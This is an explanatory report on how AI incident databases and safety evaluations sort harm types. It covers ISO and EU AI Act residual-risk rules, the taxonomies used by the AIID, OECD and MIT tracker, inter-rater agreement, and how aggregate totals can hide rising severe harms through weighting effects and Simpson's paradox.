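# Separating types of harm in AI incident databases and evaluation reports so that remaining risk can be checked

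## What is residual risk, and why does it depend on how harms are sorted?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting what the system may do without a person's approval. The two main sources of information about the remaining risk are incident databases, which collect reports of harm connected with AI systems, and evaluation reports, in which developers publish the results of safety tests. Both sort harms into categories, such as financial loss or self-harm, and may add the categories up into a single figure.

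Suppose a company that runs a chatbot records 200 harmful events in one year and 100 in the next, and announces that harm has halved. If 196 of the first year's events were small billing mistakes and four were cases in which someone followed dangerous medical advice, the company could have reached 100 by reducing billing mistakes alone. The number of medical cases could have stayed at four or risen to six, and readers couldn't tell which from the two totals.

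### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering for medical devices. *Medical devices* (2019), International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 14971, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.

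If a chatbot sometimes gives wrong drug doses, that tendency is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when a patient reads a wrong dose and might act on it. If a pharmacist catches the mistake, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. If the patient takes the dose and falls ill, it is a harm event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses much the same four categories for AI and counts near misses and harm events as incidents.

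Other definitions of an incident are narrower. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main ones and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events, while the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires that harm actually occur. Two organisations using these definitions could watch the same system for a year and record quite different numbers of incidents. The OECD also counts violations of human rights, such as a discriminatory refusal of a loan, which have no obvious place in the device standard's definition of harm.

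Severity is how bad a harm is. Medical device makers usually grade it in levels. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, uses two separate scales. One grades injuries, from life-threatening down to pain and discomfort. The other grades damage to property and the environment, from a leak of radioactive material down to a repairable fault in the device. He gives no rule for converting a level on one scale into a level on the other.

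Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, and it is the denominator of a rate. Van Vroonhoven allows a manufacturer to measure the probability of harm per use or procedure, per hour of operation, per device or across a whole population. A chatbot company can similarly choose between conversations, users and hours. The choice matters because a harm that is very rare per conversation may be fairly common per user if each user has thousands of conversations.

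### A list before it is a total

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, and then to add up the products over all the types of harm:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first type of harm for a given amount of exposure, s₁ is its severity, and n is the number of types. If a harm can happen many times, the expected number of occurrences replaces the probability. Residual risk is the same sum, with every p and s estimated with the safeguards working. Calculating R requires a separate p and s for each type of harm.

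An invented example shows how much information the total can leave out. A chatbot causes 1,000 small financial losses and one serious injury in every million conversations. Safeguard A prevents all the small losses, and Safeguard B prevents the injury. Each small loss has a severity of 1, and the last two columns use two different severities for the injury.

| | Small losses | Serious injuries | Events | Total if an injury weighs 1,000 | Total if an injury weighs 10,000 |
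|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Safeguard A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safeguard B | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With the lower weight, the two safeguards look equally good because each halves the risk. With the higher weight, A removes about 9 per cent of the risk and B about 91 per cent. Counting events is the same calculation with every severity set to one, and on that measure A appears to remove nearly all the risk and B almost none. Only the columns for losses and injuries stay the same whatever weights the reader chooses.

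Those two columns exist because someone decided to separate losses from injuries. Van Vroonhoven warns that one hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and one hazardous situation to different kinds and severities of harm. He wants manufacturers to assess these as separate risks. He also wants them to look beyond the worst case, because a milder harm that happens often can be a larger risk than a grave one that rarely happens. A category called "bad medical advice" that includes both a day's nausea and a fatal overdose has a probability, but no definite severity to multiply it by. If the company splits nausea and overdose into separate categories, each has its own probability and severity.

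### Each hazard, and all of them together

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which governs medical devices, requires manufacturers to manage risks so that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged acceptable". Manufacturers must also inform users of any residual risks.

The EU AI Act applies the same rule, in almost the same words, to systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The rule is in paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Neither law specifies who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In practice, that is first the job of the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, a provider that finds the overall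 residual risk unacceptable may not market the system, while one that finds it acceptable documents the remaining risks and passes them on in the instructions for use.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. It applies to high-risk systems. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act has a different risk management process for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots. They also note that the full set of technical standards detailing the Act's requirements was still unpublished when they wrote, although the deadline had passed. There is no public numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk in medical devices either. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but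 lets them choose the levels.

If a provider judged only the overall risk, a lower risk of one harm could offset a higher risk of another, which is why two judgements are needed. In the table above, safeguard A halves the total at the lower weight but leaves the injury just as likely. Checking serious injuries against their own limit would reveal this.

Judging hazards one at a time can miss problems with their combined effect. ISO (2020), the guidance document that accompanies the standard, explains that a device may fail overall even when every individual risk passes, for instance because many of the risks are just under the limit. Safeguards can also conflict. If one instruction tells staff never to leave an unconscious patient, who might fall off the table, and another tells them to stand behind a protective screen while the X-ray machine is on, they cannot follow both when X-raying an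 unconscious patient. A chatbot could have the same problem if one rule kept it talking to a distressed user and another ended any conversation that touched on self-harm. Similarly, warnings that each work alone may confuse the user and weaken one another when there are thirty of them.

Another, simpler reason is that a provider that judged only single hazards could split one harm into ten narrower ones, each below its limit. Whether the product passed would then depend on how the provider sorted its harms.

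However, ISO states that an analyst cannot reach the overall judgement by adding up the individual risks, as the sum R does. The probabilities belong to different harms of different severity. Some rest on test data or historical records and others on an expert's estimate. A few, including the probability of a software failure, may be impossible to estimate, which is a problem for anyone hoping to apply the method to AI. There is also no arithmetic for combining broad classes such as "minor" and "critical". The guidance allows addition only within a single kind of harm. When several hazardous situations lead to the same harm, an analyst can combine their probabilities into one probability for that harm.

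For the rest, ISO relies on expert judgement. It suggests plotting every residual risk on a chart of probability against severity and looking at how the points cluster. It also recommends using experts who have some independence from the people who designed the device. To repeat the exercise, an outsider would need the points on the chart, not just the experts' conclusion.

### Evidence from tests and evidence from use

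For AI systems, the probabilities in the list come mostly from two sources that measure different parts of the same chain: evaluations, which record what happened in tests, and incident logs, which record what happened in use.

Van Vroonhoven splits the probability of harm into P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. For the drug-dose chatbot, P1 depends on how often patients ask about doses and how often the answer is wrong. An evaluation with 1,000 dose questions measures how often the answer is wrong under test conditions. It does not measure how many patients ask, or how many of those who get a wrong answer then take the pills.

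Within that range, evaluations have several advantages. Testers choose how many questions to ask, so they know the denominator of any failure rate. They can repeat the same questions after adding a safeguard, and they can look for very severe harms before anyone is hurt. The European Commission's text for Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. But testers can only test for what they have thought of. Sidhu and colleagues write that tests before release may miss failures caused by emergent behaviour, adversarial attacks and unforeseen uses. If a harm category is missing from the test set, its risk is unknown, but a reader of the overall score could easily assume it is low.

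Incident logs record cases in which the whole chain of events leading to harm occurred with real users, so they can reveal a harm that nobody had tested for. Both device guidance and AI law use them to correct earlier estimates. ISO asks manufacturers to consider whether the frequency of a harm in use suggests that they underestimated its probability, and whether the reported injuries suggest that they underestimated its severity. The AI Act requires providers to look for further risks in the data they gather after release.

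A log includes a harm only if someone notices and reports it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents, even though these were faults in a company's own service, which it had strong reason to monitor. Where the effects are spread thinly over many people, the provider may have no way to detect them, and the log then depends entirely on reports from those harmed. An empty row in a log is therefore weak evidence of safety, and weakest for the harms that victims are least likely to connect with an AI system or to talk about.

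Some industries know roughly what share of incidents their logs miss. Wei and Heim report an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. An analyst can use that figure to estimate that ten reports represent about eleven collisions, whereas ten reports with an unknown reporting rate could represent eleven events or a thousand. The analyst also needs to know the exposure, to turn the count into a rate, and what the log counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list the last point as an open problem, since nobody has settled whether to count one incident or many when the same failure recurs or one model harms many people.

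Each kind of evidence can partly make up for what the other lacks, provided both use the same harm categories. A developer that tests for "medical misinformation" cannot check its failure rate against a log that groups the resulting cases with car crashes and factory accidents under "physical injury". This mismatch is common enough that Sidhu and colleagues count it among the field's unsolved questions. They say it is unclear how to match risk taxonomies, which describe what might go wrong, to records of incidents that have already happened.

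### Who needs to check

Four groups outside the company have reason to check its claims, and each has a different use for the list. Regulators have to decide whether the provider's judgement of each hazard, and of all the hazards together, is justified. Insurers price the remaining risk, and Wei and Heim mention estimating risk for insurance policies as one use of incident information. An insurer whose policy covers financial loss but excludes bodily injury needs the risk of financial loss listed separately.

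Customers need to know whether the product suits their own setting. Van Vroonhoven says that residual risks are disclosed so that a doctor can weigh them against a particular patient's condition and, if needed, choose a different device. A bank and a school that buy the same chatbot will likewise worry about different residual risks.

Some of the people the system affects never chose to use it. ISO observes that people see a risk differently when the exposure seems involuntary or falls on a vulnerable group, so there is little reason to expect those affected to share the company's severity weights. Their interests can also conflict with those of other people on the list. ISO describes trade-offs in which a manufacturer lets the risk to a device's user rise somewhat to reduce the risk to the patient, and asks for extra care in analysing them. If the two changes are about the same size, the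 total risk hardly changes, so the user can't tell from it that their own risk has risen.

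## How do public AI incident databases classify harm?

Regulators and insurers who want to know how often AI systems cause each type of harm usually start with public databases, because outsiders seldom see companies' incident logs. The three prominent ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. Their compilers work mostly from news reports, but they define incidents differently and have different ways of deciding which reports describe the same incident. Several research groups have sorted the databases' records into their own categories.

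### Where the records come from

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a small non-profit organisation, maintains the AIID. Its editors record alleged harms and near harms, so a case can enter the database before anyone has proved what happened. Anyone can submit a report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most contributors passed on articles they had read about an incident, although some also ran keyword searches. Human editors had assembled 1,460 incidents from these submissions.

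The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news intelligence platform groups articles about the same event, and a large language model (LLM) labels each group an incident, a hazard or unrelated. A hazard here is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, whereas in the medical device standard it is a source of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also defines more severe classes, up to an "AI disaster".

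The monitor's model generates a short reason for each label. In one case listed on the OECD site, a driverless Tesla Cybercab ran red lights and braked for obstacles that weren't there. The model labelled the ride an incident because the faults had endangered the passenger and caused fear, which it classed as psychological harm. A coder who did not count fear as harm would have recorded a near miss.

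The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident, which covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) reports that the repository classifies its entries as systems, incidents, issues or data, and that only the incidents are harms or hazards. Counting every entry as an incident therefore overstates the number of incidents. In addition to its types of harm, the repository has 15 risk categories, such as bias, surveillance and transparency.

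Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media passes these filters easily, but the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few reports are in English, may never reach the database.

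Editors can partly correct for this, but doing so changes the counts. In a roundup of new entries from mid-2026, an editor at the AI Incident Database (2026) described searching for earlier incidents in Kosovo that had received little attention from foreign media. The resulting group of Kosovo entries reflects the editor's effort more than any change in the country. The roundup includes a warning that its harm groupings do not measure how often each harm occurred.

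### Deciding what counts as one incident

The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles about the same event as separate events if they appear further apart. Such gaps are common, because a death may lead to a news report in one month, a lawsuit in another and a long feature a year later.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. For 2024, the same process reduced eight entries to one case.

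The AIID has fewer duplicates, but its entries vary enormously in how many cases they cover, so a count of them is not comparable to a count of single events such as car crashes. The same search found 12 AIID entries for 2025. Six were about individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composites that each described many cases. One composite was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Using an LLM-based tool, the researchers estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of the harm, nearly all of them from two of the composites.

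More careful editing cannot remove this problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database has one entry for the scandal. Its editors could have treated the harm to each family as a separate incident, but nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care.

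Crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system are similarly hard to count. Some have their own entries, while another entry covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. News reports often lack the technical details editors need to tell such crashes apart. Some of the AIID's editors have proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident if they have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system. Readers could then count either distinct failures or every occurrence.

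### What each taxonomy sorts by

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries, each the responsibility of the group that contributed it.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a taxonomy of harms. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) set out four conditions for an AI harm: (1) a person, place or thing experiences (2) a harm or potential harm that is (3) directly linked to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. They exclude a 2017 incident in which a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after maintenance. They include the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its software had trouble recognising a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

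CSET's coders then separate tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is observable and verifiable, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy, usually can't be observed directly. Coders also separate events in which harm occurred from near misses and from "harm issues", which are failures that put nobody in immediate danger. A self-driving car running a red light at an empty crossing is a harm issue, because the same fault could injure someone later.

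In the version of its framework for the AIID, CSET distinguishes actual from potential harm only for tangible harms, because the reports rarely contain enough detail to determine whether an intangible harm occurred. An analyst can therefore use CSET's codes to count near misses for injuries but not for discrimination.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy sorts incidents by technical cause. Coders record the system's purpose (such as recognising faces), the technology it used and the technical failure that occurred, such as bias in the data. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential" because news reports seldom explain how a system works. Paeth and colleagues point out that GMF suits some incidents poorly. When a criminal makes a convincing deepfake, for example, the software has worked as designed, so there may be no technical failure to record.

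The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository has two more taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy has seven areas of risk, divided into 24 subdomains.

The domain taxonomy is only partly oriented towards harms, although Sidhu and colleagues describe it that way. "Misinformation" is arguably a type of harm, but "malicious actors" describes who caused it. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, notes that the taxonomy is about types of risk and has no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or damage to property.

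### One event under each taxonomy

Hoffmann and Frase use the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners as an example of tangible harm. The crashes killed 346 people and destroyed both aircraft. The same event appears to be the third record in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project that applies several taxonomies to the AIID. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces part of that record, which is dated 2018 and lists passengers and crew as the people harmed. The table combines these published codes with the entries a coder would probably make under the GMF and MIT causal taxonomies.

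| Taxonomy | What it sorts by | Codes for the 737 MAX crashes |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Type of harm, and whether it occurred | Physical harm, occurred; property damage, occurred |
| GMF | Technical cause | Goal: stabilise the aircraft; technology: automatic flight control; failure: reliance on a faulty sensor |
| MIT causal | Who, intent and timing | AI system; unintentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain | Area of risk | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
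| MIT tracker severity scale | How bad each type of harm was | Direct physical harm: 4, where the highest rating is 5 |

CSET counts the crashes once under physical harm and once under property damage, so its category counts can add up to more than the number of incidents. The MIT domain counts add up to the number of incidents because each incident has only one domain. Of the 1,498 incidents in the data that Giudici and colleagues used, 314 were under AI system safety, failures and limitations. The record just before the crashes, which involved harm to warehouse workers, is in the same domain as the crashes and has a physical severity of 2. The domain total therefore doesn't distinguish the crashes' 346 deaths from a much less serious accident.

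CSET's categories don't separate harms by severity either. In its version for the AI Incident Database (AIID), any injury is a physical harm, even scraped skin. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity later.

It is also unclear how many incidents to count. The tracker seems to have one record for both crashes. The OECD's four-day window would probably produce at least two, since the crashes were more than four months apart. Under CSET's approach the count might even be zero, because CSET lets each user define AI. An analyst interested only in machine learning would leave the crashes out, since the aircraft's flight-control program followed fixed rules.

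Hoffmann and Frase code the Dutch benefits case as both financial loss and differential treatment, because the accusations put families into debt and fell disproportionately on immigrants. A coder who has to choose one MIT domain would most likely choose discrimination, and the domain totals would then omit the debts.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The tracker's severity scale was meant to fill this gap. Mylius began the project in 2025 with a tool that called an LLM, Claude Sonnet, twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms and assigned the MIT categories. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm using only the structured list from the first, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stored a short justification for every label, which helps others trace mistakes.

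The company Arcola AI now runs the process. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 harm categories, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten are based on CSET's work. Five of these are tangible: physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are malicious or toxic content, unequal treatment of different groups, violations of human or civil rights, harm to democracy, and loss of privacy. The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

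Before these additions, a coder would have had no obvious category for a chatbot user's mental breakdown. Even with 13 categories, the scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from automation, because it rates incidents one at a time.

An incident can cause several types of harm, so the counts overlap and a reader shouldn't add them. Mylius also warned that a given level does not mean the same thing in different categories, so a 3 for privacy and a 3 for physical harm are not equally bad.

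The lowest level, negligible (a rating of 1), covers incidents with no reported harm of a given type as well as those with very slight harm. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, the plane crashes have a 1 for privacy, presumably because nobody reported a privacy harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a 1 and only ten have a 5. Counting every rated incident as a case of financial harm would include hundreds in which nobody is known to have lost money.

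Giudici and colleagues' analysis shows how easily this can mislead. They treated levels 1 to 5 as positive severity and calculated how unevenly incidents were spread across the levels for each type of harm. Environmental harm ranked highest on their relative index, at 0.461, and they suggested that the highest-ranking categories might deserve closer examination when people set priorities.

However, the paper's formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating. Environmental harm also had the lowest scores on a separate measure that rises with the severity of the ratings. Nearly all the incidents must therefore have been rated 1 for environmental harm, which came first largely because hardly any incidents involved it. The paper does caution that a high index does not by itself indicate greater severity or prevalence.

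### How far people and models agree

According to the tracker's website, the LLM's classifications match expert consensus about as well as two experts' classifications match each other. The website cites an article listed as forthcoming. The most detailed results published so far come from a small pilot reported in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The team compared eight LLMs' classifications with those labels.

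For severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases that one rater put at level i and the other at level j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater used each level. The weight wᵢⱼ is (i − j)², so a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

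The two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.31 on severity, which the usual scale calls only "fair", but they could still have agreed on most cases. Suppose two people rate 100 possible harms. Both choose the lowest level for 90 and agree on a higher level for two. In the remaining eight, only one of them chooses the next level up. They agree on 92 of the 100, yet kappa is just 0.29, because most of that agreement would be expected by chance. Of the ten cases in which at least one person saw some harm, they agree on only two. An outsider who wants to know how much harm of each kind occurred depends on those ten cases.

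Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' score on severity, but that score was low, at 0.31. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the models had to match a consensus the reviewers reached after discussion, whereas each reviewer had to match another person's first judgement, which probably contained more mistakes.

Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where the reviewers' kappa was 0.56. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level on all five taxonomies in the study. That test used the same ten incidents that the team had used to improve the instructions, so the result may not hold for other incidents. With ten incidents, changing a single label also moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points.

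The reviewers rated only the ten original types of harm, so the pilot provides no evidence about psychological harm, epistemic harm or child sexual exploitation and abuse. The team plans to run a larger study and hold back some human-reviewed incidents for checking. Before the pilot, Mylius had estimated from spot checks that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more variation in qualitative categories such as civil rights than in quantitative ones.

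*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and had people independently code a random sample of 150. Agreement was acceptable for harm categories but only moderate for failure modes, or how the AI systems went wrong. This may be because the reports describe injuries and losses better than they describe software.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared LLM labels with one person's labels on whether each of 100 incidents was an example of people relying too much on AI. The labels matched for 78 per cent of the incidents, with a kappa of 0.53.

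Agreement was much lower in the *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compared a well-known list of security risks with a large set of incidents. A single reviewer labelled incidents without seeing the models' consensus labels and disagreed with those labels 75 per cent of the time. The analysis attributes this to ambiguous categories, but with only one human reviewer, it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement was due to the reviewer.

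CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the match. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, while others might call it emotional distress and therefore a harm. Paeth and colleagues report that CSET's repeated revisions to its definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it. How much such disagreements change a count depends partly on how rare the category is.

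### Several taxonomies or one standard

Sidhu and colleagues state that nobody has applied any taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database. This is true of human coding. Paeth and colleagues report that in 2024, 214 of more than 750 incidents had codes from the CSET taxonomy and 188 had codes from the GMF taxonomy. If machine labels count, the MIT tracker is an exception. Its June 2026 data covered 1,498 incidents, roughly the whole database at the time.

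Human coders have fallen behind mainly because the work is slow. CSET spent a year annotating about 100 incidents for the first edition of its taxonomy, while the AIID roughly doubled in size between 2024 and 2026. CSET also meant its annotations to illustrate what was possible, not to cover every incident. GMF's coders have good reason to skip incidents without a technical failure, and the AIID does not require contributors to cover the whole database.

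The AIID also chose not to adopt an official taxonomy, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues largely defend this choice. They argue that inconsistent definitions of an incident cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. After a plane crash, for example, an engineer trying to prevent another one needs to know about the faulty sensor, while an insurer needs to know about the deaths and the lost aircraft.

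A single fixed standard would also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy of AI methods developed before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

The argument for one standard is that people need to compare results. Hoffmann and Frase observe that the AIID and AIAAIC both show steep growth in incidents but give quite different totals, probably because they define and collect harms differently. Analysts who use different databases may therefore make different recommendations and be unable to tell why. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports some consensus on broad areas of risk, including people's physical and psychological well-being, human rights, political and economic structures, and the environment. That consensus does not settle harder questions, such as whether a passenger's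 fear counts as harm.

As a compromise, Hoffmann and Frase propose that organisations share CSET's basic structure, add their own categories and document every change so that others can translate between the versions. Researchers can also apply several taxonomies to the same incidents. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, each incident has one EU risk level, one causal label and as many MIT domain labels as apply. A coder using this scheme could put the Dutch case under more than one domain, although the domain totals would then overlap.

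When checking remaining risk, using different taxonomies is much easier to justify for causes than for harms. Two teams can use different lists of technical faults without changing their injury counts. But if they define "physical harm" differently, or one team counts a single crash as two incidents, they cannot compare those counts. Shared harm categories and a shared rule for counting incidents would solve most of this problem, and researchers could still add other taxonomies.

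LLMs make it easier to relabel every old incident when a taxonomy changes, which Mylius gives as one of the main reasons for automating classification. But relabelling also changes the historical figures. The tracker's team plans to reclassify the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions, so a category could grow or shrink without any new incidents. Readers can tell these changes from real ones only if the old labels remain available alongside the new ones.

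## What is lost when different harms are counted together?

Adding harm categories together would lose information even if everyone used the same categories and labelled every case correctly. The total can fall while severe harm doubles, or while every kind of harm becomes more common. The three worked examples in this section are invented. Most of the real evidence comes from death statistics and drug trials, where researchers have faced the same problem for much longer.

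### Common harms dominate the total

Suppose a chatbot causes both mild and severe harmful events, and every use is an opportunity for either. The company changes its safeguards, with these results:

| Events per million uses | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 450 | −50% |
| Severe | 10 | 20 | +100% |
| Total | 910 | 470 | −48% |
| Total if a severe event counts as 100 mild ones | 1,900 | 2,450 | +29% |

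The percentage change in a total is the average of the percentage changes in its categories, weighted by each category's original share. Mild events made up 99 per cent of the original events, so they determined almost all of the change in the total. If severe events had risen tenfold, to 100, the total would still have fallen by 40 per cent.

The bottom row depends on how many times worse a reader considers a severe event than a mild one. At a weight of 45, the two changes cancel out exactly. Overall harm rose if the weight is higher and fell if it is lower. Readers can calculate this break-even point only if they have the separate rows.

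### When every rate rises but the overall rate falls

Many harms can occur only in certain kinds of use. A chatbot can't give dangerous medical advice to someone who wants a poem, for example. Each category then has its own exposure, and the overall rate is a weighted average:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here wₖ is category k's share of all exposure, and rₖ is the rate of harm within that category. The shares add up to one. R is only a rate of events here, whereas in the earlier formula for risk it included severities.

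In the second example, a company counts harmful answers in medical and general conversations. Over two years, the number of medical conversations stays the same while the number of general conversations grows ninefold.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 500,000 | 4,500,000 |
| Harmful answers in them | 5,000 (1%) | 67,500 (1.5%) |
| Medical conversations | 500,000 | 500,000 |
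| Harmful answers in them | 50,000 (10%) | 60,000 (12%) |
| All harmful answers | 55,000 (5.5%) | 127,500 (2.55%) |

Both rates rose, and the number of harmful answers more than doubled. The overall rate still fell by more than half because general conversations, which were safer, grew from half of the total to nine-tenths.

Combining groups can hide or reverse a trend that holds within every one of them, which is known as Simpson's paradox. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) describes a real case, published in 1882 by the Danish economist Harald Westergaard. He recorded 341 deaths among Danish doctors. Based on national death rates for men of the same ages, he expected 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate death rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected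 number rose to 392 and doctors looked fairly healthy. The number rose because doctors had spent about 80 per cent of the years he studied in Copenhagen and the towns, where death rates were higher.

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but separating them by context revealed significant worsening in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper connects this to Simpson's paradox. If the model answered the same questions before and after training, though, each context made up the same share of the test both times, and a full reversal was impossible, because an average with constant weights must rise if everything in it rises. The case would then be closer to that of the mild and severe events above, because the average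 hid a change in one part of the test.

### Separating changed rates from changed shares

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting a change in an overall rate into two parts. With a prime (′) marking the second year, the formula is:

R′ − R = Σ (r′ₖ − rₖ)(wₖ + w′ₖ)/2 + Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ)(rₖ + r′ₖ)/2

The first sum is the rate effect, which is the part of the change that comes from the categories' own rates. The second is the mix effect, which comes from their shares. Each uses the average of the two years for whatever it holds constant. For the chatbot, in percentage points:

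- Rate effect: (0.5 × 0.7) + (2 × 0.3) = +0.95
- Mix effect: (0.4 × 1.25) − (0.4 × 11) = −3.9

The overall rate fell by 2.95 points even though the company's answers became more harmful, because the change in what people asked about lowered the rate by more than the more harmful answers raised it.

Other versions give different figures. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes one that applies the old rates to the change in shares and the new shares to the change in rates, which gives a rate effect of +0.65 and a mix effect of −3.6. Using the new rates and old shares instead gives +1.25 and −4.2. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, avoid choosing by reporting a third part, the interaction, for the two changes acting together. They studied a decline in how much of the work described in US job advertisements could be sped up by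 generative AI. Changes in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, changes in the content of similar jobs for about 39 per cent, and the interaction for the rest.

Every version gives a positive rate effect for the chatbot because both rates rose. When some rates rise and others fall, the sign of the effect can depend on the method, so a company should choose its method before it sees the results.

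A simpler approach is to keep the shares fixed. If the company applies the second year's rates to the first year's shares, the overall rate rises from 5.5 to 6.75 per cent. Statisticians call this direct standardisation. Keiding and Clayton trace it to an actuary named Neison, who seems to have devised it in late 1843. He was responding to a proposal to compare the health of districts by average age at death, and he objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages.

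A mix effect can also be a real improvement. Suppose the company still had a million conversations in the second year, but had cut medical ones from 500,000 to 100,000 by referring people to a nurse helpline. The shares would have changed in the same way, and harmful answers would have fallen from 55,000 to 25,500. If the nurses gave good advice, the company would deserve credit for referring people to them.

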